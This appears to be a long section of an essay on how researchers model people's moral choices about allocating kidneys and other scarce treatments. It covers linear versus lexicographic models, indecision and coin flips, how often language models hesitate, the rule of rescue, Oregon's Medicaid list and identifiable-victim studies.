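Psychologists distinguished predicting a judgement from explaining it long before anyone modelled kidney choices. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Paul Hoffman (1960) studied how people combine test results and other facts into a judgement about a person. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. A chemist who reports only the formula gives true and useful information about a sample but doesn't identify the mineral. Hoffman thought a formula that predicts someone's judgements can likewise be true and useful without identifying the mental process that produced them.

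He also made the point with arithmetic. For positive numbers, X + Y equals the square root of X² + 2XY + Y². The two formulas therefore predict a judge's decisions equally well, although the first requires only one addition and the second requires squaring, multiplying and taking a root. Even perfect prediction can't establish which calculation the judge performed, or whether the judge performed either.

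Hoffman wrote that nobody knew how accurately the weighted-average formula represented the process underlying people's judgments. Dawes later read him as making a stronger claim, that judges do *not* compute a weighted average and the formula only simulates what they do. Hoffman held that a model that predicts well and leads to testable consequences is good enough for science, whether or not it resembles anything in the judge's head. Cousins and colleagues want a model that does resemble the judge's thinking, at least for decisions about health care and sentencing.

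Hoffman's own data illustrate that a linear model can predict a judge's estimates closely and still differ from the judge's own account of them. Two judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine items of information, twice, several days apart. Hoffman fitted linear weights to each judge's estimates and allowed for how much they varied between the two occasions. The weights accounted for virtually all of the consistent variation in the first judge's estimates and about 82 per cent in the second's. He then asked both judges to divide 100 points among the nine items according to how much they had relied on each. The first judge, whose estimates the model predicted better, described the weights less accurately than the second.

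### Models that don't need the right weights

Dawes went further and used weights that nobody had estimated. In one of the studies he reviews, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Each number below is a correlation between predicted and actual grades.

| Method | Correlation with actual grades |
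|---|---|
| The judges themselves, on average | 0.33 |
| Linear models of the judges, on average | 0.50 |
| Random weights with the right signs, on average | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| Fitted weights, tested on new cases | 0.57 |

A linear model of a judge predicted grades better than the judge did. Several researchers, including Dawes, had explained this by saying that the model extracted the judge's underlying policy and removed the inconsistency. But models with random weights of the same signs did equally well, so the judges' particular weights contributed nothing beyond their signs. Dawes calls these models "improper" because their weights are not the ones that best fit the outcome. He concluded that the skill lies in knowing which attributes to look at and whether each raises or lowers the prediction.

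His paper also reports a case in which one-reason decision making slightly outperformed weighted models. Bank loan officers had to identify which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time, and linear models of the officers were right 72 per cent of the time. In two earlier studies of the same task, models with weights fitted to the outcome had classified about 78 per cent of new cases correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80 per cent correctly.

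Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators have built a research programme on results like this one. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that ignoring information can make judgements more accurate as well as quicker. A model with many adjustable parameters fits chance features of the cases it has seen, which makes its predictions about new cases less accurate. A simple rule is less prone to this error. Exploring Economics, an educational website, describes tests on questions such as house prices, death rates in cities and school drop-out rates. Regression fitted the known cases better, but tallying and Take The Best predicted new ones better. However, in a passage that Collins quotes in *The power of heuristics*, the group says that only some simple heuristics will perform well in any given environment.

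These contests measure how well a procedure predicts facts, which it can do even if nobody uses it. But they suggest that a lexicographic rule might rival weighted models at predicting people's choices. To fit such a rule to someone's kidney choices, a researcher needs to learn only the order of the attributes and the direction of each, so it might predict new choices better than a weighted model when answers are scarce. Cousins and colleagues found that their two-stage model needed fewer answers than its competitors to become accurate, especially with simulated decision-makers. But their comparison didn't include a plain lexicographic rule or a plain tally, so the simplest accounts of how their participants decided remain untested on that data.

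### Choosing pairs on which the models disagree

Adding more random pairs would be an inefficient way to settle the matter. The person described earlier decides by decades of life only when the patients differ by two. Her rule and the best linear weights would disagree on about nine of 383 random pairs, and only about three of those would end up in the test set.

A researcher who suspects such a rule can build a pair to test it:

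| | Patient A | Patient C |
|---|---|---|
| Decades of life gained | 3 | 1 |
| Dependents | 0 | 6 |
| Score with weights of 1 and 1.1 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Choice under the rule | Gets the kidney | |

With the weights from the table of rules, the logistic choice rule gives patient C a 99 per cent chance of being chosen. The shortcut selects A, because the patients' ages differ by two decades and it doesn't consider dependents. If the person picks A here and in a few similar pairs, the linear weights don't describe how she chooses.

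The test works because six dependents is far outside the range of 0 to 2 used to fit the weights, but this also means that a curved additive model could explain the result. Such a model also favours A if extra dependents soon stop adding to a patient's score. To rule this out, the researcher can return to the original range, give C two dependents instead of six, and add a patient B who would gain two decades and has one dependent. The rule then selects B over A, C over B and A over C. No set of scores can produce this cycle, whether linear or curved. The person should judge each pair many times, mixed in with others, because someone whose ranking changes from day to day can also appear to choose in circles.

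A different pair of questions can test for a cut-off on waiting time. The first could be a choice between patients who have waited 1 and 4 years, and the second between patients who have waited 4 and 7 years, with the patients alike in everything else. A model with linear weights gives the longer wait the same advantage in both choices. Someone who ignores waits of less than five years has no preference in the first but clearly prefers the patient who has waited 7 years in the second.

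Cousins and colleagues also tried a drift-diffusion model, which uses response times. It was right 89 and 88 per cent of the time in the two studies, no better than the logistic classifier. But the pairs were random here too, and close decisions tend to be slow under most theories. Pairs on which the theories predict different speeds would be more informative. The first example in this topic used weights of 0.1 for a life-year and 0.6 for a dependent. With those weights, if two patients would each gain 20 years, but one has three dependents and the other none, a person who adds up scores should decide quickly, because the gap is 1.8 points. A person who puts life-years first finds a tie and has to move on to the next attribute. If instead one patient would gain 30 years and has no dependents, and the other would gain 18 and has two, the scores are equal. The adder should then be slow, while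 the lexicographic decision-maker can stop after the first attribute.

People's accounts of their decisions become more useful when researchers turn them into predictions. Hoffman did this with an interview from a 1957 study, in which a counselling psychologist known as Psychologist D explained how he judged sociability from eight personality scores. D said he looked for patterns, mostly ignoring scores near the average and considering some scales in pairs that mattered only if both were extreme. Hoffman fitted a model with those features to D's judgements. Its predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.88, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary linear model. D had also overestimated how much the paired scales influenced him, and Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

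Hoffman called any general conclusion from one psychologist reckless, and the result may reflect how he translated D's rule into a formula. D described a cut-off at one standard deviation above the average, but Hoffman represented it with a smooth curve and multiplied the paired scores together. A closer version of D's rule might have done better. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explores whether language models can both predict people's choices and explain them. Its results will need similar care, because a fluent explanation that accompanies a correct prediction could still describe a procedure the person never used. The explanation would need to predict what the person does in pairs like A and C, where a set of weights predicts a different choice.

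## What do people do when they cannot decide or lack information?

If 50 of 100 people give the kidney to patient A and 50 to patient B, the logistic choice rule assigns the two patients equal scores. It does the same if one person picks each patient half the time. But an even split can arise in at least four ways.

People may make random errors, such as misreading a number or clicking the wrong button. They may face a conflict of values, because A's dependent and B's ten extra years both matter to them and neither clearly matters more. They may lack facts, such as whether A's dependent is a toddler or an elderly parent, in which case some will imagine one and some the other. The outcome may also be uncertain, since "20 life-years" is a forecast and even B's doctors can't know how long the transplant will last.

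| Cause of the split | If one asks the same people again | What could change the split |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers vary without a pattern | More care, or averaging many answers |
| Conflict of values | Some people stick to one side, others waver | Further thought, but no new fact about the patients |
| Missing facts | Answers vary with what people assume | Supplying the facts |
| Uncertain outcomes | Answers vary with people's guesses and attitudes to risk | Better forecasts, if anyone can make them |

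The logistic rule treats carelessness, indecision and missing information alike as noise. One can derive it by assuming that people add a random error to each patient's score and choose the patient with the higher result. The error covers everything that the recorded attributes don't explain. Someone who clicks carelessly, someone who is torn, and someone who would choose firmly if she knew the age of a patient's dependent can therefore all end up with the same fitted scores. This matters little for forecasting survey answers. But a hospital that wants to act on people's judgements should probably ignore the careless clicks, tell the person who lacked information the dependent's age, and ask the torn person what she wants the hospital to do.

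### A margin for indecision

Someone who is torn between A and B might want the hospital to flip a coin. Under one simple rule, the hospital chooses A or B only if that one's score leads by more than a set margin, and otherwise flips a coin. In our original example, A scores 2.3 and B scores 2.2. With a margin of 0.2, A's lead of 0.1 is too small, so the hospital flips a coin.

The logistic rule gives A a 52.5 per cent chance, which is almost the same. The rules' results differ more as the lead grows. If A had waited 9 years instead of 7, A would lead by 0.3. Someone using the margin would then always choose A, while the logistic rule would give A only a 57 per cent chance.

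They also lead to different allocations when an algorithm acts on the scores. An algorithm that always favours the higher score gives every such kidney to the patient like A because of a tenth of a point, while one that applies the margin gives half of them to patients like B.

This kind of indecision isn't transitive. Suppose a third patient, C, scores 2.05. The person flips a coin between A and B and between B and C, but chooses A over C because A leads C by 0.25. Her firm preferences can't form a circle, since she only prefers patients with higher scores. However, a hospital that compares the patients two at a time could flip between A and B and then, if B wins, between B and C. A quarter of the time, C would win the second flip and get a kidney that the person would rather have given to A.

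### How often people reverse their answers

Asking people the same question repeatedly helps to distinguish those who waver from those who disagree with one another. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had participants judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and attributes in a new order to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers designed three of these pairs to have an obvious winner and three to be controversial.

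In the larger of the two studies, 52 people answered at least half of the questions. They departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time on the controversial pairs and at most 1 per cent of the time on the obvious pairs. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

One controversial pair closely resembles our patients A and B. The first patient would gain 10 years, has one elderly dependent and has waited 5 years. The second would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited 3 years. The answers split 52.9 to 47.1 per cent, mostly because participants disagreed with one another while answering fairly consistently themselves. The average participant gave the same answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if everyone had chosen at random. This figure can't fall below 50 per cent, because it counts whichever patient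 the person chose more often.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals. On this pair, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds). Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2 per cent of the time, so they rarely noticed a slip.

Difficulty explains more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, people with larger gaps answered more consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This is partly circular, because the researchers fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including the reversals, and switching between two patients brings their fitted scores closer together. The pattern also fits both rules above. A person who sees a small gap may be making errors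 about which score is higher, or may be choosing at random because she considers the gap too small to matter.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two sessions with the same person matched for about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 per cent for different people. The researchers then simulated a participant who followed a lexicographic rule without error, starting with waiting time. Predictions from different simulated sessions matched for only 89 per cent of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to identify the rule exactly. The researchers took the difference between 80 and 89 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide, but someone with fixed weights and occasional lapses of attention would also fall short of 89 per cent.

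Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) give better evidence of change in a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, which analysed answers from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven attributes favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. This time the researchers estimated difficulty from the pairs they did not repeat, so they didn't use the same answers to measure both difficulty and consistency. People were again less consistent on difficult pairs.

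They also found that models of two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Ordinary slips should be no more common after a long gap than after a short one, so some people probably changed how they decided. Some came to use fewer attributes, perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about or because they had grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient. A hospital would want to respect the change in the first case and disregard it in the second, but the choices may look the same in both.

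### What people mean by a coin flip

None of these participants could decline to choose, which McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) saw as a problem in *Indecision Modeling*. They presented 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups of about 60 people and let only one group answer "flip a coin".

| Group | Answers for the more popular patient | Answers for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
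| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | Not allowed |

People who were allowed to flip a coin did so 30 per cent of the time. If they had no preference in those cases, they would have split evenly when forced to choose, and the more popular patient would have received about 77 per cent of the forced answers. That patient actually received 83 per cent. Assuming that the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when forced to choose. Many of them evidently leaned towards one patient but preferred not to act on it.

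In one choice between two patients, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. When a coin flip was also an option, 35 of 62 people took it, and only 22 picked that patient. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar case in which two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. A large majority of people who have to choose favour the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can.

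Freedman and colleagues warned that reliable agreement on whom to choose doesn't show how much the difference matters. Under the logistic rule, a split of 54 to 6 implies a lead of about 2.2 points, over twenty times A's lead over B in our example. Yet most people who had the option preferred to flip a coin. The margin rule can represent both the agreement and the reluctance to act on it if the survey includes a coin-flip option.

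In a second study, the researchers examined when people flip a coin. They recruited two new groups, each with 132 people after exclusions, and gave everyone 40 random pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and dependents. Again, only one group could flip a coin. For each of the 106 people who flipped at least once, the researchers fitted several models to half of that person's answers and tested them on the other half.

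| Model | The person tends to flip a coin when | People for whom it fitted best | Typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | the scores are close | 29 | 43% |
| Large lead | the scores are far apart | 11 | 41% |
| Both low | both scores are below a cut-off | 8 | 41% |
| Both high | both scores are above a cut-off | 22 | 44% |
| Conflict | neither patient is sufficiently better on every attribute | 0 | 39% |
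| Ordinary logistic model | | 5 | 41% |
| Neural network | | 30 | 32% |
| Random answers | | 1 | 33% |

The last column shows each model's median test result converted into a probability. With three possible answers, guessing would give each answer a probability of 33 per cent.

The small-lead model is a noisy version of the margin rule. The score for choosing A is A's lead over B, the score for choosing B is B's lead over A, and the score for flipping a coin is the margin. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. If A leads by 0.1 and the margin is 0.2, the person chooses A 34 per cent of the time, chooses B 28 per cent and flips a coin 38 per cent.

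No model was clearly best. The neural network fitted the most people best, but it predicted the typical person's new answers worse than guessing because it overfitted the 20 answers it was trained on. Among the other models, the small-lead model fitted the most people best, but the both-high model did slightly better for the typical person. Some people may flip a coin because the patients are too similar, and others because they can't bear to refuse either of two patients with such strong claims.

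The conflict model's formula scores each patient only on the attribute where that patient compares worst. People could be torn between attributes without thinking like that, which may explain why the model did so badly even though conflicting attributes seem an obvious reason to hesitate.

McElfresh and colleagues also report that the small-lead and large-lead models predicted forced choices better than the ordinary logistic model did. This may be an artefact of limiting every weight to between −1 and 1. Both formulas double the gap between the patients' scores, so within that limit they can represent more decisive people than the logistic model can. The two models did equally well on forced choices despite making opposite assumptions about when people are indecisive, which suggests that those assumptions didn't cause the improvement.

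### Do language models hesitate?

Language models can give different answers to the same question because the software picks their words partly at random. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson and his co-authors presented each model with 14 pairs of patients 60 times. In nine pairs, the patients differed in only one attribute, and the other five pairs required a trade-off. Among human respondents, 17.31 per cent of answers went against the majority. The eight models in the comparison departed from their own most common answers less often, with rates ranging from 0.24 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 6.19 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

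However, taking sixty samples from one model is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people once. The human figure mostly reflects disagreement between people with different values, and a single person would also be fairly consistent. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, individuals departed from their usual answers at most 1 per cent of the time on obvious pairs and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on controversial ones. By that standard, the models' consistency isn't remarkable. Dickerson and his co-authors reply that they don't treat a model as a population. They are concerned that many people may consult the same model, in which case the minority view almost disappears from the advice they receive. That is a good reason to worry about relying on one model, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks doubts a person would have.

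In a more direct test, the models could choose to flip a coin, but they did so far less often than people. The researchers also tried replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording mattered for some models, but all of them still rarely took the option.

The researchers then trained four smaller models further on 3,960 answers from the 132 people in the coin-flip group of McElfresh and colleagues. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 45 per cent of these people's other answers before the training and 66 per cent afterwards. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers got 64 per cent right. All four models began to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips were on questions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more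 than 75 per cent of the flips that people made. This was partly because the models were given information about the two patients but not about the person judging them. People flip for different reasons, so even a perfect model of the average person would often flip on the wrong questions.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a newer test had nearly the opposite result. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models to allocate a kidney between two patients, testing seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning. One patient had no unhealthy habits, while the other drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly, which may have contributed to the illness. Most people give the kidney to the first patient. The models generally chose to allocate it at random and were, if anything, more likely to do so with extended reasoning.

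The models chose at random even though they rated the second patient as highly responsible for the behaviour, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 for people. They also tended to label it unfair to allocate a kidney on the basis of behaviour. A random choice can therefore express a settled principle rather than doubt.

In the earlier test, models had usually favoured the lighter drinker. The newer models may have different values, but the questions also differed. Hosseini and colleagues stated that the first patient received treatment "on the basis of Patient B's negative attribute", which invites a judgement about whether that reason is fair in a way that a list of ages and drinks does not. How often a model flips a coin on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to how often it will on another.

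### Filling in the missing facts

People who lack a fact can ask for it or guess. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, four of the twenty participants said they needed more information to make a firm decision. The researchers point out that someone who makes different assumptions at different times will give inconsistent answers, even if her values never change.

Guesses also affect the weights. Eight interviewees used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. If a survey gives only the patients' ages, the weight on age will include whatever people infer from it, and that weight should shrink if the survey also gives life expectancy. A researcher who used the weight from the first survey in the second would count prognosis twice. Comparing the two surveys can also help explain why respondents disagree. If the disagreement disappears once they learn the patients' life expectancy, missing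 facts were the cause, but if it stays as wide as before, conflicting values are more likely.

### Choosing when nobody knows the outcome

When the missing information is about a future outcome, the standard method is to multiply the benefit of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results to get the expected benefit. Suppose B would gain 20 years from a successful transplant but has a 40 per cent chance of rejecting the kidney, while A would gain 10 years and has a 5 per cent chance of rejection. If a failed transplant adds nothing, the expected gain is 12 years for B and 9.5 for A.

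Expected benefit, like the QALY, is a product, so the effect of one attribute depends on the others. The attributes in Keswani and colleagues' repeated survey included the years gained from a successful transplant and the chance of rejection. Raising the chance of rejection from 10 to 50 per cent reduces the expected benefit by 8 years for a patient who stands to gain 20 years, but by only 4 for one who stands to gain 10, so no fixed weight for rejection can be right for both.

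People often have no reliable probabilities to multiply, or no time, and turn to shortcuts. How much a shortcut costs depends on the case.

Age is a good proxy for prognosis when the patients' ages are far apart and nothing else about their health is known. Suppose a forecast based on age is typically off by about 6 years for each patient, with independent, normally distributed errors. If the forecasts for two patients differ by 12 years, the patient with the longer forecast will gain more years about 92 per cent of the time. If they differ by 2 years, this falls to 59 per cent. Age is also a poor proxy when better evidence is available, as when a 60-year-old is fit and a 40-year-old has severe heart disease. Two interviewees wanted to give lower priority only to patients much older than the others, which is when age is most informative.

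First come, first served requires no forecast. If the order of arrival is unrelated to prognosis, using it to choose between two patients gives up, on average, half the difference between their expected gains. That is 5 years per kidney when one patient would gain 20 years and the other 10, but only 1 year when the forecasts are 2 years apart, so little is lost by using it in close cases. It does worse when some patients deteriorate quickly while they wait, or when well-connected people can more easily join the list early. A person might sensibly use forecasts when they are far apart and the queue when they are close, but this kind of rule can lead to circular choices among three patients.

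Ignoring small probabilities is safe when little depends on them. The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by what is at stake, so overlooking an extra 2 per cent chance of rejection overstates the expected benefit to a patient who would gain 20 years by about 0.4 of a year. That is too little to change the decision if this patient is expected to gain several years more than the next. The shortcut fails when small probabilities are all that distinguish the patients. If two people need the same ventilator, and one has a 3 per cent chance of surviving on it and the other a 1 per cent chance, someone who treats both chances as zero might flip a coin. Over 1,000 such decisions, about 20 people would survive if each were made by coin flip, compared with about 30 if the ventilator always went to the patient with the better chance.

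Equal division suits goods that come in small units when each additional unit helps a patient less. If the first five doses of a drug add 8 years to a patient's life and the next five add only 2, splitting ten doses between two patients gains 16 years, while giving all ten to one gains 10. Equal division also protects against guessing wrongly about which patient will respond. But if each patient needs at least eight doses to benefit, splitting the ten equally helps neither patient.

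People may also divide equally when they aren't uncertain. About a quarter of the answers from Ahlert and Schwettmann's students gave both patients equal treatment time, although the students knew exactly how much each patient would gain from it. They can't have been hedging against a bad forecast, so at least some of them probably considered equal time fair in itself. A single kidney can't be divided, but patients can be given an equal chance of receiving it, and someone who asks for a coin flip may likewise consider equal chances fair in themselves.

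## Can a utility model contain the rule of rescue?

An expected-benefit calculation treats removing a 1 per cent risk of death from each of 100 people as equal to saving one person who would otherwise certainly die. People often spend money differently. In 1987 an eighteen-month-old American girl, Jessica McClure, spent 58 hours trapped in a well. Nobody let the cost limit the rescue, and in the following months the public gave her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) point out in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* that similar spending on preventive care for children could save hundreds of lives.

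The ethicist Albert Jonsen named this impulse the rule of rescue in 1986. März, Holm and Schlander (2021) recount in *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* that Jonsen had taken part in official assessments of new medical technologies. He noticed that decision-makers readily used cost-effectiveness to decide whether to fund a treatment that improves life, but would not refuse a life-saving treatment on that ground alone.

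An extra weight can represent the rule of rescue if people value a rescue more than other ways of producing the same benefit. But no fixed weight can represent it if they think cost is irrelevant once a life is in danger, because any fixed weight implies a price above which they would not fund the rescue.

### Oregon's list

Health economists usually compare treatments by the QALYs they produce, which are years of life multiplied by a quality rating from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). A treatment that turns 10 years at 0.5 into 15 years at 0.8 raises the total from 5 to 12, a gain of 7 QALYs.

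The ratings often come from asking people about their own health. In a time trade-off, someone who thinks 10 years with a condition are as good as 8 years in full health rates the condition 0.8. In a standard gamble, she imagines a treatment that will either cure the condition or kill her. If she would accept it only when the chance of a cure is at least 80 per cent, the rating is also 0.8.

A funder with a fixed budget can then rank treatments by cost per QALY and work down the list until the money runs out. Around 1990, Oregon tried something similar to decide what Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, would cover. Its commission ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments. Surgery for ectopic pregnancy and for appendicitis, both usually fatal without treatment, came just below dental caps and splints for a jaw disorder. The commission found such results unacceptable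 and stopped ranking by cost-effectiveness alone.

The physician David Hadorn argued in 1991 that surgery and a dental cap had nearly the same cost-effectiveness ratio because surgery brought a far larger benefit but also cost far more, not because Oregon's data were wrong. *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) gives a simple example. One treatment costs $100 and yields 0.01 QALYs, and another costs $10,000 and yields 1 QALY. Both cost $10,000 per QALY, so a funder who cares only about QALYs should be indifferent between giving 100 people the first and giving one person the second. Hadorn thought most people would prefer the second if it saved a life, because "people cannot stand idly by when an identified person's life is visibly threatened".

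Baron and Ubel tested a different explanation. They had 70 people rate 16 treatments, such as removing warts, and told them to take cost into account. They then showed each person a priority list built from their own ratings, with the costs printed beside the treatments. Forty-seven people wanted to change the order. On average, they moved up treatments that cost more (a correlation of 0.11) and treatments that did more good (0.10). These correlations are small, but people who gave cost and benefit the same weights throughout should not have systematically reordered a list based on their own ratings.

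Baron and Ubel think people consider both cost and benefit when they rate a treatment, but look mainly at the benefit when they inspect a ranking. An earlier study they describe found the same reversal with road safety. Most people preferred a programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million to one that saved 30 lives for $12 million. But when a similar group was asked how many lives the more expensive programme would need to save to be equally attractive, they usually gave a number above 100, which implies that they should prefer the cheaper one. This looks like the prominent-feature heuristic from the kidney interviews, with benefit as the prominent feature.

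The ratings may also be distorted. In another study, people rated life with a pea-sized cyst on the hand, which hurts mildly once a month, at 92 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). Taken literally, this rating implies that curing 13 such cysts would do more good than saving a life. A list built on ratings like these will rank minor treatments too high even if nobody feels an urge to rescue. Some of the objections to Oregon's list may therefore have had little to do with rescue. However, Baron and Ubel's participants were editing an imaginary list and could not see anyone in danger.

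Oregon's commission next sorted the treatments into categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Within each category, the commission then ranked treatments by their outcomes and by whether the order seemed reasonable. The categories work much like a lexicographic rule, since a treatment can't outrank one in a higher category just by being cheaper.

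### Five things that usually come together

Hadorn's phrase conflates several features of a rescue. McKie and Richardson (2003) aimed to separate them in *The rule of rescue*, and other writers have since added cases in which only one feature is present.

| Feature | Meaning | A case that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | We know who will benefit | A funding panel has met one patient but not another with the same illness |
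| Imminence | Death is near | Two people will die at the same age, but one has a week left and the other a year |
| Visibility | The public can see the danger | Two children are trapped, and only one is on television |
| Severity | The harm is death or something close to it | A patient will develop arthritis next month |
| Concentrated risk | A few people carry most of the risk | A vaccine endangers only people with a certain gene |

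Sinclair, in *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, uses the example of a funding panel to argue that identifiability has no moral importance. In England, a hospital consultant can ask a panel to fund a treatment for a patient with unusual needs. Suppose the panel agrees, then writes a general policy for such cases using the normal cost limits. Under that policy, it refuses the next patient, who is clinically identical. The second patient would have good reason to complain if the panel's only explanation was that it had met the first.

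The philosopher Weyma Lübbe argues that urgency comes from the approach of the last moment when anyone can still help, which may be long before death. A melanoma that has not spread will not kill the patient this month, but it would be absurd to wait until it has spread and then call the treatment a rescue. März and colleagues extend this argument to Covid-19. They cite death rates well above 25 per cent among infected people over 85, for whom the last good opportunity to act came before infection, and conclude that vaccines and protective equipment for them were also rescue measures. If they are right, the rule covers much of what health services call prevention, and a model can't identify rescues solely by how soon the patient will die.

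Sinclair suggests that we mind sudden death more than sudden disability because a dying person needs time to settle her affairs, say goodbye and make sense of her life, while someone facing years of pain does not need to say goodbye first. On this account, the relevant attribute is how much notice the person has had, which is in neither the QALY nor the usual lists of patient attributes.

### Does it matter who the victim is?

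Jenni and Loewenstein ran the first systematic test of why people favour identified victims. They wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in one respect. In one pair, a new programme would save either 25 of the 50,000 people who die each year on American roads or all 25 who die at one junction. In one version of the study, 86 people rated the importance of each scenario without seeing the pairs side by side. In the other, 41 people directly compared the scenarios in each pair.

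| Which is more important to save? | Ratings: first / second / equal | Direct comparison: first / second / equal |
|---|---|---|
| A victim with a description, or an anonymous one | 8 / 13 / 64 | 4 / 1 / 35 |
| Ten certain deaths, or ten expected deaths | 26 / 6 / 54 | 11 / 8 / 19 |
| 25 people out of 25, or 25 out of 50,000 | 44 / 13 / 29 | 21 / 3 / 17 |
| Someone already exposed to a poison, or someone about to be | 12 / 24 / 50 | 7 / 9 / 25 |

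A personal description made no detectable difference. Deaths that were certain to happen seemed more important than statistically expected deaths only when people couldn't compare the two, which suggests that people would not defend the distinction on reflection. The proportion saved mattered with or without the comparison. But a programme that saves everyone at one junction may sound more likely to work than one that saves 25 people somewhere in the United States, so some participants may have been judging whether the programme would work rather than the risk.

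In a second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, Jenni and Loewenstein described the programme more fully to reduce this problem. It would prevent two pedestrian deaths a year at a city junction, and only the comparison group varied. People rated its priority 0.91 points higher on a ten-point scale when the two deaths were among 4 at the junction than when they were among 1,700 in the state, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The same people imagined running a hospital and turning down a measure that had a 0.1 per cent chance of saving a child. They felt 0.79 points more responsible, on a seven-point scale, if the measure was treatment for a child already in the hospital than if it was screening for the whole community.

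Someone who cares about the concentration of risk can still use a score. She might square each person's risk and add the squares. Removing a certain death then scores 1, while removing a 1 per cent risk from each of 100 people scores 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. The score is additive across people but not linear in risk, so it violates only the last of the conditions for weights discussed earlier.

Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that such a score would guide policy well, because one can nearly always redraw the group. A disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of the population kills as many people as one that kills a tenth of everybody. Sinclair replies that the choice of group need not be arbitrary if we use everything we know about each person's risk. Suppose a vaccine will kill 1,000 of the 50,000 people who receive it. If we know nothing about who is vulnerable, everyone has a 2 per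 cent risk and the squared score is 20. If we know that only the 10,000 people with a genetic marker are in danger, each of them has a 10 per cent risk and the score is 100. Sinclair's approach removes the arbitrariness, but discovering the marker would make the same 1,000 deaths seem five times as bad.

### Giving to one person and choosing between people

Most research on identified victims since then has concerned charity. In a 2007 experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 for filling in a survey and then asked for a donation. Those who read about a hungry seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. But the effect has turned out to be weaker than this. In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, equivalent to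 about a tenth of a standard deviation. Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated the 2007 work with about 1,000 people and found no effect, though their participants made only hypothetical donations.

Even a strong effect on donations would be weak evidence about allocation. A donor moved by Rokia's photograph may give money she would otherwise have kept, and she sees nobody lose by it, whereas a hospital committee that gives a patient a kidney because of a photograph denies it to someone else.

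Wiss, Andersson and colleagues (2015) built that conflict into their experiments in *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*. They told 1,232 participants that one child in Kenya would receive a dose of measles vaccine unless the participant chose to give vaccine to five other children instead. They promised to make a real donation in line with each answer. Only some participants saw the single child's name, age and photograph.

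| Participants | Chose the single child when unidentified | Chose the single child when identified |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish students, first experiment | 37% | 26% |
| Swedish students, second experiment | 22% | 21% |
| American adults | 33% | 52% |

The American figures come from the version that described the single child first. In the version that described the five first, 29 per cent chose the single child when the child was unidentified and 41 per cent when the child was identified.

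In a logistic model, the age- and sex-adjusted American results correspond to an extra 0.79 points for an identified child, and the combined Swedish results to a penalty of 0.33, though the Swedish estimate is also compatible with no effect. Wiss and colleagues suggest that Swedish students resented the pressure to favour a particular child. Their evidence is that the students agreed more strongly that he should not get "special treatment" when they knew his name, but the students answered that question after making their choice, so they may have been justifying it. Wiss and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,270 Swedish adults on healthcare priorities, in which identifying a patient again had a negative effect.

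Across all three experiments, about a third of the participants gave the vaccine to one child instead of five. The vaccine was already meant for the single child, so many of these participants may have been refusing to take it away from him. The scenario also lacked most of the features of a rescue, since measles did not threaten anyone that week. The choices therefore don't show that these participants gave rescue a weight of five or more. The experiments do establish that one fixed bonus for being identified can't describe both the participants who chose the one child and those who chose the five.

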